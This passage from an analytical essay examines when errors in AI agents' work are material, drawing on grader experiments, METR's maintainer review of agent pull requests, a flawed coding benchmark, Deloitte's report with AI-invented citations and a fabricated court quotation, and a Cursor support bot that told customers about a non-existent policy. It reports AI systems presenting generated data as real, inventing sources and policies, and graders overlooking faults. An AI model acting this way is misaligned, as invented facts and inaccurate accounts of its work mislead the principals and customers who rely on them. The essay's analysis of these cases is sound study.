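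The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in only 38.3 per cent of attempts. The other 61.7 per cent did not necessarily contain material errors, because an answer fails if it misses any requirement, however unimportant. The professionals also started from work at which AI models had already failed them. The requests averaged about 11 requirements each. A model that met each of 11 requirements 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in about 40 per cent of attempts.

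### Seven planted faults

A principal may want a second model to review an agent's analysis. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested what such reviewers notice. He had seven models find some data, analyse them and write a paper, based on an assignment for statistics students. The same models then graded the projects against 26 criteria.

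For one part of the study, he took a finished project about earthquakes that ran properly and had scored well. He made seven copies and put a different fault in each. Each model graded every copy three times, with access to the code and a record of its run. The graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. The table shows their average score and the scores from GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, the strictest graders in the study overall.

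| Planted fault | All seven graders | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded earthquake data | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| An adjustment for latitude missing from the model, though the paper still claims it | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| A wrong main finding in the headline | 92% | 87% | 82% |
| Tests that read the data but check nothing | 92% | 88% | 80% |
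| The wrong organisation named as the source of the data | 93% | 90% | 83% |
| An association described as a causal effect | 93% | 86% | 85% |
| A broken reference to a table | 95% | 93% | 84% |

Only the invented data changed the average score much. Six of the graders gave the copy with invented data zero every time, while Haiku 4.5 gave every copy 100 per cent. The fault is realistic, because 15 of the 21 projects that Haiku 4.5 first submitted as a writer received zero for presenting generated data as real.

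The wrong main finding lowered the score by only 3 points on average. That fault would mislead someone who acts on the headline alone more directly than any other in the table, except perhaps the invented data. The missing adjustment, which few readers would notice, lowered the score by 5 points. When one model graded the same project three times in another part of the study, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, so a user with a single grade could not tell a wrong headline from ordinary variation. Opus 5.5 gave the copy with the false causal claim 3 points more than the original.

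The graders may have noticed the faults even where they deducted few marks, because the marking scheme allowed them to penalise a wrong main finding by a few marks under one of the 26 criteria. The score collapsed for invented data because a special rule gave the whole project zero. Alexander's experiment used only one project and did not include a version in which a wrong main finding also meant zero, so it cannot show whether the other six graders would have enforced such a rule as reliably.

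## Code: what maintainers rejected in agents' pull requests

Unlike an analysis, code is often used for years by people who never read it. Most programs also keep changing after the first version, and programmers have a routine for this. Someone who wants to fix a fault edits a copy of the code and sends the edits back with a short explanation. This proposal is called a *pull request*. A *test suite*, which is a set of small programs, then runs the edited code and compares the results with the expected ones. A test for the bakery's ordering page might order two £3 loaves and check that the total is £6. Finally, a *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the program, reads the edits and either asks for changes or *merges* the edits into the program.

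When an agent writes the code, the principal's first decision is usually whether to merge it. Later she decides whether to run the program on real orders, add features to it, and trust it with customers' card details. A fault that does not affect one of these decisions may matter a great deal to another.

Running the tests takes almost no effort, but whether it is safe to rely on them alone depends on how often a maintainer would accept code that passes.

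### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two judgments. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Agents try to fix the problems, and an automated grader tests their code. METR took existing solutions by GPT-5 and four Claude models, and recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, on 95 of the problems.

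METR told the maintainers that the code in each pull request had passed an automated grader, but not whether a human or an agent had written it, though the maintainers may sometimes have guessed. METR also asked them to ignore the usual requirement that contributors supply their own tests. Waiving this requirement favoured the agents.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 per cent, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. If an agent's code passes the tests on 58 problems out of 100 and the maintainers accept it on 23, the gap is 35 points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives 34, which reduces the gap to 24 points. METR's actual average gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after. Even with the correction,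 the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed.

The correction treats every rejection of human code as noise, so it overstates the agents' performance if some of that code had real faults. It understates their performance if the maintainers recognised some of the old human pull requests and approved them with less scrutiny.

The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. With so few maintainers, this difference may depend more on who the maintainers were than on the projects. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could get right half the time. It was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, though both estimates are imprecise.

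These rates are out of date, since the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Each agent also had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their code after feedback. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that even a tenfold gap closes fast if AI abilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

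### Which decision each fault affects

METR asked the maintainers to give a main reason for each rejection. These invented examples from the bakery's ordering page show how the three reasons affect different decisions.

| Reason for rejection | Example | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails at its core function | The new discount for regular customers doesn't work | Whether to use the new feature |
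| The code breaks other code | The discount works, but customers stop getting receipts | Whether to run the new version at all |
| The code is of poor quality | The discount works, but the agent wrote it into seven separate places | Whether to build on this code, and what to budget for later changes |

METR ranked failures of core function as the most serious. For the bakery owner, though, the broken receipts may be worse than a broken discount. She will probably try the discount because she asked for it, but she has no reason to check the receipts.

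A plain acceptance rate doesn't show these differences. The rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions went from failing the tests to falling short only on quality. Anyone who cared mainly about whether the code worked would have seen a bigger improvement than the acceptance rate showed.

The maintainers could only accept a pull request or ask for changes, and those changes may take only five minutes. METR therefore also asked how close each pull request was to being ready. When it counted those at least 80 per cent ready as accepted, the uncorrected gap fell from 35 points to 24. Finishing touches therefore explain perhaps a third of the gap, and most of the rejected code needed more work than that.

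Rejections outside the experiment are harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. Maintainers had closed most of them without comment or review, and sometimes the only reason they gave was that the request looked like AI. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 5.9 per cent of 306 rejected fixes were passed over for another pull request, for instance one that fixed the same problem better.

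Maintainers may also reject code because an agent submitted it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes changes to the crewAI project that stalled when a bot account submitted them, though the same deletion was accepted from a human author. Such a rejection can't show that the code contained a material error, because the code was the same.

### Is bad style material?

Code that is merely ugly does the same thing as tidy code, and the bakery's customers will never see it, so there is a good case for calling bad style immaterial. Taste also varies, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human code that their own projects had once accepted. Maintainers don't seem to reject much over formatting alone. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that style and formatting accounted for only 3.7 per cent of rejections, although many maintainers recorded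 no reason.

But a maintainer who merges code has to work with it later. Suppose the agent wrote the bakery's delivery charge into seven places in the program instead of one. A programmer who charges £60 an hour could change it in one place in 15 minutes, for £15, but finding and changing all seven takes two hours and costs £120. If the owner changes the charge twice a year for three years, the bad style costs her an extra £105 each time, or £630 in total. It can also cause billing errors, because if the programmer misses one of the seven places, some customers will pay the wrong charge.

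If she only needs the page for a Christmas fair and will delete it in January, the same code costs her nothing extra. Bad style can therefore be material when someone is likely to change the code later and the style makes those changes noticeably more expensive or riskier. One oddly named variable rarely does that, though two hundred might.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. They sorted the criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging the code, and non-blockers, which might not. Readability and code style are usually non-blockers. This sorting is close to a judgment of materiality by the people who will use the work.

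One blocker, however, concerns code that produces the correct output. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if a maintainer later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved.

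Because this change may never happen, it helps to weigh the probability of harm against its magnitude, as the Supreme Court does. The change is not a remote possibility, since programmers put warnings into one function so that they can later change them all at once. The harm from half a warning is usually small, but the agent had also left undone part of what the maintainer asked for. The maintainer's decision to treat this as a blocker seems reasonable, if strict.

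### Newer agents

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has more blockers and larger tasks. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 per cent.

Code that fails any blocker scores zero. Code that clears them all scores a weighted share of all the criteria and can still lose marks for style, so these scores are not acceptance rates. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5 per cent of its attempts, and perhaps in many more. The tasks also differ from METR's, and their instructions are deliberately incomplete, so the results can't show how much of METR's gap has closed.

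Cognition sells a coding agent, and it said when it launched the benchmark that it did not plan to publish the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists results for an earlier version in *FrontierCode 1.1*, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail code that works. METR had the maintainers look at failed solutions to 27 problems, and they found that the grader had rejected valid code on only one of them. A later benchmark rejected valid code on a much larger scale.

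Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* takes its tasks from the history of real projects. An agent's code passes if it satisfies new tests that the old code failed and doesn't break the tests that the old code passed. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In July 2026 OpenAI, which had earlier recommended the benchmark, published an audit of it, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

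An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five experienced software engineers examined each one and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

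Three of the four main kinds of fault can lead to the rejection of good work:

- The tests insist on details that the instructions never mentioned.
- The instructions omit a requirement that nobody could reasonably guess.
- The instructions point towards the wrong behaviour.

The fourth fault has the opposite effect, because tests that check too little let incomplete code pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the review by agents. OpenAI's 30 per cent is therefore not the share of tasks that reject correct code.

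The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Even if the instructions had specified two, the failure wouldn't show whether the missing space mattered. Nobody would notice it on a web page, but it could shift every price one place to the left in a file that another program reads by counting characters.

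So a pass shows that the code gave the expected results in the cases tested. That is good evidence against a material error in those cases if the tests check what the user needs. It is no evidence about other cases or about how hard the code will be to change later. A failure shows only that the code's result differs from the one the test expects. Someone still has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong, and whether the difference would affect a decision.

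### One missing day

Programmers often make off-by-one errors, in which a program stops one step too early or too late. Suppose an agent writes a function that should collect all the bakery's orders for a month but stops a day early. The owner uses the function in two programs.

The first is a throwaway script that she will run once to find June's best-selling cake for a poster. Leaving out 30 June changes the winner only if the top two cakes are almost level. If the chance of that is 3 per cent, and advertising the runner-up would lose her £20 of profit, the expected cost is 0.03 × £20 = 60p.

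The second program sends monthly bills to 12 cafés that each buy about £40 of bread a day. The bakery delivers every day except Sunday, so about six in seven months end on a delivery day. In those months, the program leaves £480 of bread (12 × £40) unbilled. The expected cost is about £411 a month (6/7 × £480), or £4,900 a year.

In both programs the function skips about 3 per cent of the month, which is less than the auditors' 5 per cent. The error is immaterial in the script, but in the billing system it costs about 8,000 times as much in a year. The cafés are also unlikely to complain about bread they weren't charged for, so the owner may not find out for a long time.

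The tests could easily miss it. If the agent tested the billing system on the orders for May 2026, the total would be right, because 31 May was a Sunday, but a test on the June orders would fail.

If the owner likes the script, she may ask another agent to build the billing system from it, and a 60p error could then grow to thousands of pounds.

### Merged without a reader

Some people merge agents' code without reading it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted 230 merged pull requests by agents in May and early June 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had some following. No human other than the author had reviewed 44.3 per cent of them. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 87.5 per cent for Cursor's agent to 33.3 per cent for Claude Code, though 230 pull requests is a small sample for six agents.

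Unreviewed merges are common for human code as well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project merged 34.5 per cent of its agents' pull requests and 30.5 per cent of its human ones with no human review. The similarity offers limited reassurance, because a person who writes code knows what is in it, while an agent's code may be merged without anyone knowing.

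Maintainers in some projects are careful about what they merge. In five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, they merged only 12 per cent of the agents' pull requests that no third party had approved, compared with 61 per cent of those from humans.

The records are also hard to interpret. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71 per cent of agents' pull requests in the projects studied received a review, but 58 per cent of those reviews involved only other agents. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of all the pull requests, though more people may have read the code without commenting. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 79.1 per cent of 364 merged pull requests showed no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer, which could mean that nobody looked or that someone looked and was satisfied.

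An approval recorded under a person's account may not have come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) searched the logs of a financial technology start-up for approvals and merges by agents. The researchers point out that a log can show that an agent issued the command, but not who decided that the agent should issue it.

In *Escobar*, payment was strong evidence that a defect was immaterial only if the government actually knew about it. Merges should be treated the same way, as strong evidence only when the maintainer knew about the defect. A maintainer who comments that a function has a confusing name and merges the code anyway probably didn't think the name mattered much. But if she merges the billing system without reading it, her decision is no evidence of whether the missing day mattered. Counting merged pull requests as free of material errors would give the best results to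 the agents whose users check their work least.

Unreviewed merges show how much people rely on the tests and on the agent's own description of its work. If a principal won't read the code, the description may be her only chance to learn of a problem before she sends out the bills. If the agent wrote "I tested this only on May, which ended on a Sunday," she would have a reason to ask for one more test.

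## Documents: Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A written report can't be run against a test suite, so readers have to check it by following its references. If a sentence cites a book that doesn't exist, it has no support from that reference and readers can't use the reference to check it. In 2025 the Australian arm of Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, gave a government department a report with several such references. When they were discovered, Deloitte said the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

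Deloitte's staff carried out the review and wrote the report, using AI tools for parts of the work, including the footnotes. Although they were not an autonomous agent, the department was in much the same position as someone who delegates to one. It accepted a document containing a language model's errors, found out about them later, and had to decide how much they mattered.

### A review of automated penalties

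Unemployed Australians have to apply for jobs and attend appointments to keep their benefits. Since 2018 a largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has given demerit points to people who don't meet these requirements and has suspended, cut or cancelled their payments. After a series of faults, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system worked as the law required. Accounting Times reported that the contract was worth A$440,000.

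Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a Final Report dated 4 July. *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reported that years of hasty fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. The law requires an official to make a decision before certain penalties apply, but the system appeared to decide everything by itself. Another 45 people had lost their payments after the department ordered a halt to cancellations of that kind. Brookes reported in *‘Failure on top of failure’* that the review could not give the assurance the government had wanted.

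The department (DEWR) checked the Final Report before accepting it. Papers it released under freedom-of-information law include an email of 1 July listing 12 faults (DEWR, 2025). Nine were broken links in footnotes, and three concerned page numbers. The list did not mention that one of the cited books did not exist.

### The invented book and the invented judgment

An academic who studies welfare alerted a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, who on 22 August asked about four works cited in the Final Report. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had written neither. The report cited one of them six times, with six different page ranges. The third, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist. The fourth, an article by Terry Carney, was real, but the report gave it the wrong title.

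Five days later the journalist asked about a court case. Deanna Amato had sued the government over a welfare debt calculated automatically under the scheme Australians call Robodebt. The report quoted the judge as ruling that officials cannot lawfully reduce someone's entitlements because of "an assumption unsupported by evidence". It cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, but the order has no such paragraphs and does not contain those words. The report also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration dispute.

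The department then went through the footnotes one by one. It could not find at least a dozen of the works cited in the Final Report, though some, such as an old government factsheet, may once have existed. Many other faults were small, such as a wrong year. Checking by hand was also unreliable. The department noted three times that a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman was number 2 of 2017, not number 3, but twice marked the same mistake as accurate.

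Deloitte explained the cause on 2 September in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Near the end of the review, Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the staff supplied a list of sources and a style guide. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

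The department had agreed to the use of a different AI tool, for analysing the system's code. In its reply to Deloitte, included in a second set of papers from DEWR (2025), the department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told it that AI had caused them. The department asked for the final instalment back, which was A$97,587.11, or about 22 per cent of the reported price. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the firm was set to make a partial refund.

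Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September. The department put the new Final Report online on 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, as the Canberra news site Region pointed out. The report's methodology section now disclosed the use of AI, but Deloitte wrote in its covering letter that this addition recorded the agreed tool for analysing code. None of the changes listed in the letter would tell readers about the tools behind the false footnotes. Anyone who connected the new disclosure with the errors in the news would probably have blamed the wrong tool.

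In its notice of the correction, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), DEWR described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Four months later it had to replace the report again. DEWR's current page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), dates the latest update to 3 February 2026 and gives only "identified corrections" as the reason.

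### The recommendations did not change

Deloitte's defence shifted as more errors emerged. On 22 August it assured the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". The invented quotation, which the journalist raised the following week, was in neither. By 26 September Deloitte conceded that the summary of the Amato case on page 58 had contained errors, but it maintained that none of the corrections changed a finding or recommendation. The department's spokesperson also told Accounting Times that the recommendations stood.

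This defence has considerable merit, because removing every false reference from the Statement of Assurance would leave as much evidence for its main findings as before. The department queried at least part of six of the Statement's first ten footnotes. These support background about how the system is meant to work. It marked as accurate footnotes 17 to 29, which support the findings about the computer system and the cancelled payments. Those footnotes cite interviews, internal documents, legislation and the department's own announcements and data. For example, the finding about the 45 people rests on what the department confirmed to Deloitte.

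Under the test in *TSC*, an error can be material even if it changed no conclusion. These errors would look immaterial only under a stricter test that required a changed conclusion. Materiality depends on whether a reader who knew the truth would have given the recommendation the same weight. "The recommendations did not change" describes what the author did, and an author can keep a recommendation for any reason, including embarrassment.

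### What an opinion implies about its basis

A recommendation is an opinion, and an opinion can mislead even if the person who gives it believes it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, had sold shares using a document in which it said it believed it was obeying the law. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too.

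The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan's opinion added that a reasonable investor takes such a statement to imply something about how the company reached its view. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, investors may be misled even though the belief is honest. An opinion can also contain a factual claim. In another of Kagan's examples, a company says it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. If it has no such technology, the claim about the technology is false, even if the company sincerely believes its picture is the sharpest.

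A footnote works like that "because" by asserting that a particular source exists and supports the sentence. Deloitte also gave an opinion on the report in the Statement of Assurance: "We believe that the statements made in this report are accurate". Deloitte may well have believed this, but a department that had paid for an assurance review would take it to mean that someone had checked. In an apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

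*Omnicare* is an American ruling about selling shares, so it did not bind Deloitte. Its limits also help the firm. Kagan wrote that a reader cannot expect an opinion to mention every fact that points the other way, and that disclaimers affect what a reader can expect. Deloitte's Statement warned that it was not legal advice and gave no warranty that the information the department had supplied was complete or accurate. Those warnings would prepare a reader for gaps in the department's records, but not for a citation to a book that does not exist.

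### Striking out each reference

Removing a false reference and checking what still supports the sentence shows how the reference affected a reader's grounds for believing the sentence. The table gives the results for five faulty references, the first three from the Statement and the other two from the Final Report.

| Faulty reference | What it supported | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
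| The book on welfare law that Crawford did not write | The claim that Deloitte had reviewed academic literature | One article, which the Statement and the Final Report place in different journals |
| An article from 2003 that the department could not find | The statement that benefits depend on looking for work | A government guide cited in the same footnote |
| A policy overview from 2018 that the department could not find | The statement that the system is meant to tell deliberate breaches from accidental ones | Deloitte's word |
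| Carney's article, under the wrong title | The recommendation to develop an overall strategy for the computer system | Deloitte's finding that unplanned fixes had damaged the code |
| The judge's invented words | The account of the Amato case | An order that does not contain the quoted reasoning |

The second error hardly matters, since most readers already know the fact and can look it up in the guide. How much the third matters depends on the reader. The department knows what its own policy is for, but a welfare lawyer arguing that the system departs from its purpose can no longer rely on the document she would have cited.

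The first error matters even though no finding rests on it. Deloitte gave the book as an example of the scholarship it had reviewed, so the false reference misdescribes how the firm did the work. It resembles the case of the company that never asked a lawyer. The department might not have cared about scholarship if it had commissioned only an analysis of code, but it had asked whether the system was consistent with social security law.

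Carney's article shows why a correct title isn't enough. According to the journalist's query, Carney argues against rigid conditions for benefits. Deloitte had cited the article in support of a modular system, one built from separate parts that programmers can change independently. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that modular software would allow for individual treatment and human judgment. That may be right, and the two positions are compatible, but an argument against rigid rules is not evidence that modular software would fix them. A reader who thought a specialist in welfare law had endorsed the design can no longer rely on that endorsement. The state of the code still supports the recommendation, and was always the better reason for it.

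The invented quotation is the most serious of the five errors. The department was deciding whether its system could lawfully cut people's payments automatically, and the quotation attributed to a federal judge an answer to almost exactly that question. The parties had agreed on the order in Amato's case. An official could have repeated the false quotation in legal advice or assumed a court had settled the point. Deloitte's own finding didn't depend on the quotation, because the firm relied on legislation that requires an official to decide. The quotation could therefore be material to a reader's view of the law without affecting any recommendation.

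The same procedure works for an agent's report. Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent whether to sell gluten-free bread, and it recommends doing so in a report with three invented references. The first supports a remark about the history of rye, so losing it doesn't weaken her reasons for following the recommendation. The second is cited as one of five surveys showing demand, so losing it weakens them slightly. The third is the only source for the claim that she may bake both kinds of bread in one oven, so without it she has no grounds for believing that claim, even if it is true.

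### Invented citations at a research conference

The same defence came up in January 2026 over papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, said it had found at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of the conference's accepted papers. The conference replied that even if about 1.1 per cent of papers contained incorrect references because of language models, this did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. It suggested that some researchers may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference.

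This is reasonable as a claim about results. If a paper reports that a new method recognises images more accurately than an old one, the evidence is the experiment, and an invented work in the list of earlier research doesn't change the measurements. But some of a paper's other claims do depend on its citations. If a proof relies on a theorem from a cited paper that doesn't exist, that step is unsupported. If the researchers claim that nobody has tried their idea before, their list of earlier work is the evidence that they looked. So "not necessarily" is right, but someone still has to check each citation to find out whether any of the paper's claims depend on it.

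Readers of a research paper can often check its main evidence, for example by running the published code, but outside readers of Deloitte's report can't, because some of the interviews and documents behind its findings are "held on file". The published references are the part that anyone can look up, so readers can use them to judge how careful the firm was. Errors in the references are a reason to worry about the rest of the report.

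### Whether to trust the author again

An error that leaves the present recommendation intact can still affect a later decision, such as whether to hire the same firm or how closely to check its next report. The department made this distinction in its September letter. It noted Deloitte's assurance that the recommendations stood, but warned that the errors risked undermining the "substance and credibility" of the analysis. The department's reaction was mixed evidence of the kind *Escobar* relies on. It demanded part of its money back because of the errors, but it kept the recommendations, so the errors apparently did not change what it would do about the benefits system.

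Australia's main welfare council, ACOSS, used the findings in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* to demand that the government scrap the system. ACOSS needed the report to withstand criticism from people who disagreed, and an invented judgment makes it easier for them to attack. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* proposed barring suppliers from government work for up to five years for unethical conduct.

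If any loss of trust makes an error material, though, every typing mistake might count, and there would again be too many trivial corrections. It helps to ask how much more often that kind of error appears in careless work than in careful work. Suppose the bakery owner has 1,000 reports from agents. In 900 of them the agent opened its sources, and in the other 100 it wrote from memory and added references afterwards, but she can't tell which are which.

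- If 1 per cent of the careful reports and half of the careless ones contain an invented reference, that makes 9 careful reports and 50 careless ones. A report with an invented reference has a 50 in 59 chance of being careless, or 85 per cent.
- If 80 per cent of the careful reports and 95 per cent of the careless ones contain a typing mistake, that makes 720 and 95. A report with a typing mistake has a 95 in 815 chance of being careless, or 12 per cent, barely more than the 10 per cent she started with.

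The department also found a letter missing from the word "Department's" in Deloitte's report. The numbers are invented, but they show why that typo is no reason to doubt the interviews, while citing a book that doesn't exist might be.

How much reason the false references give to doubt the rest of the report depends on what caused them. If Deloitte's staff worked from real sources and a formatting tool garbled the references at the end, the errors are evidence about the footnotes and little else. Deloitte's replacement references allow a partial test of this explanation. Deloitte replaced the book attributed to Crawford with a chapter she co-wrote, published by the same press in the same year. A tool could have garbled the reference to the chapter into the reference to the book, but Deloitte used the same chapter to replace all six citations and gave no page numbers.

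Adams's article is harder to explain as the repair of a garbled title. The original reference was to a 2012 article on lessons from the social security system. Deloitte replaced it with her 2014 article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, introduced by "Cf" ("compare"), and added a second work by two other scholars. It looks more like Deloitte searched for something to cite for an existing sentence. An agent that discovers a false reference should check whether anything supports the sentence it was cited for. If nothing does, the agent must change the sentence as well as the reference.

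The cause of the errors also determines what a client should recheck. A department that knows a formatting tool produced the footnotes can concentrate on them, but if it hears only that "a few titles" didn't match, as Deloitte first told the press, it can't tell where else to look. Deloitte therefore arguably made a separate material omission by not mentioning the AI tools, and it did so after it knew about the errors.

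### The price of an error

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how mistakes in finished work affect people's willingness to use a tool again. Their experiment showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, depending on the group, and the mistakes fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

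Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Because the bid doesn't set the price, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents |
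| 5 | 21 cents |

The errors did not harm the participants, who had no use for the first ten diagrams. They were immaterial under any test tied to those diagrams, but they lowered the bids by up to 22 per cent. This supports treating future reliance as a separate decision.

If the tool's success rate carried over to the new diagrams, a try would be worth 45 cents after one error (90 per cent of 50 cents) and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and so had good reason not to expect the same success rate. Anthis and colleagues also expected mistakes on simple diagrams to lower bids more than mistakes on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

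The experiment had no group that saw an error-free tool, so it can't show how much the first error reduces trust. The tool's errors were also easy to see, and participants received a summary of how often it had failed. The department had no such summary in July. An invented reference lowers a client's trust only once someone finds it, and until then the client may rely on the author far too much.

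### A scale tied to decisions

Medicine has a simpler way of sorting errors in documents. In *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) studied clinical notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could affect the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. Because the scale specifies in advance which decisions matter, a doctor can apply it without guessing what the reader might care about.

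Doctors compared 450 notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. The notes came from 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, so the rates below average over good and bad versions. The rates also come from an older model, and today's are probably different.

| | Invented statements | Omitted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
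| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |

An invented statement was more likely than an omission to be a major error, but omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a doctor who reads only the note can see a drug that the patient never mentioned, but not an allergy that the model left out. Similarly, someone who checks an agent's document only for invented references may miss most of the material errors.

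Most of Deloitte's errors would be minor on a similar scale if the department was deciding which parts of the benefits system to repair and which penalties to pause. The invented court judgment might be major, because the department had to decide what the law allowed and "could affect" is a low threshold.

The clinical scale doesn't account for how an error affects trust in the rest of the work. A doctor who finds a harmless invented detail in a note, such as the patient's fondness for gardening, would record a minor error but might sensibly read the next fifty notes more slowly. Anyone who adapts the scale to agents' documents could also call an error major if knowing about it would change how much of the remaining work the client checks.

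## Emails: an invented policy sent to Cursor's customers

The department that ordered Deloitte's report could check it before acting on it. An agent usually emails someone other than its principal, and that person may act on the email before the principal has read it. In April 2025 the company behind Cursor learned from its customers that its agent had been telling them about a policy it had invented.

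Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with AI. Cursor had begun logging some programmers out when they switched computers. A user who complained to customer support got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy. Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread quickly among programmers after a user posted it on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News.

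### What the company confirmed

On Reddit, Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

The email's wording is less certain. It reportedly said that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but according to eWeek, that wording comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Goldman doesn't say how many customers received such an email.

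Accounts of the cancellations also differ. Goldman's article opens with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only reports that users were cancelling. The title of *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, also mentions cancellations, whereas eWeek reported that some users threatened to cancel. Anysphere did not answer Fortune's questions. One customer told Fortune that she had stopped using Cursor's agent, but her reason was a persistent error message, about which support kept sending her the same canned reply.

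The invented policy was material even if nobody cancelled. A programmer who works on two computers would reconsider a subscription that covered only one, or might buy a second subscription. If she had known that a bug was causing the logouts, she could have waited for a fix. The email also made the bug harder to find, since a customer who thinks the logouts are deliberate has no reason to report them again.

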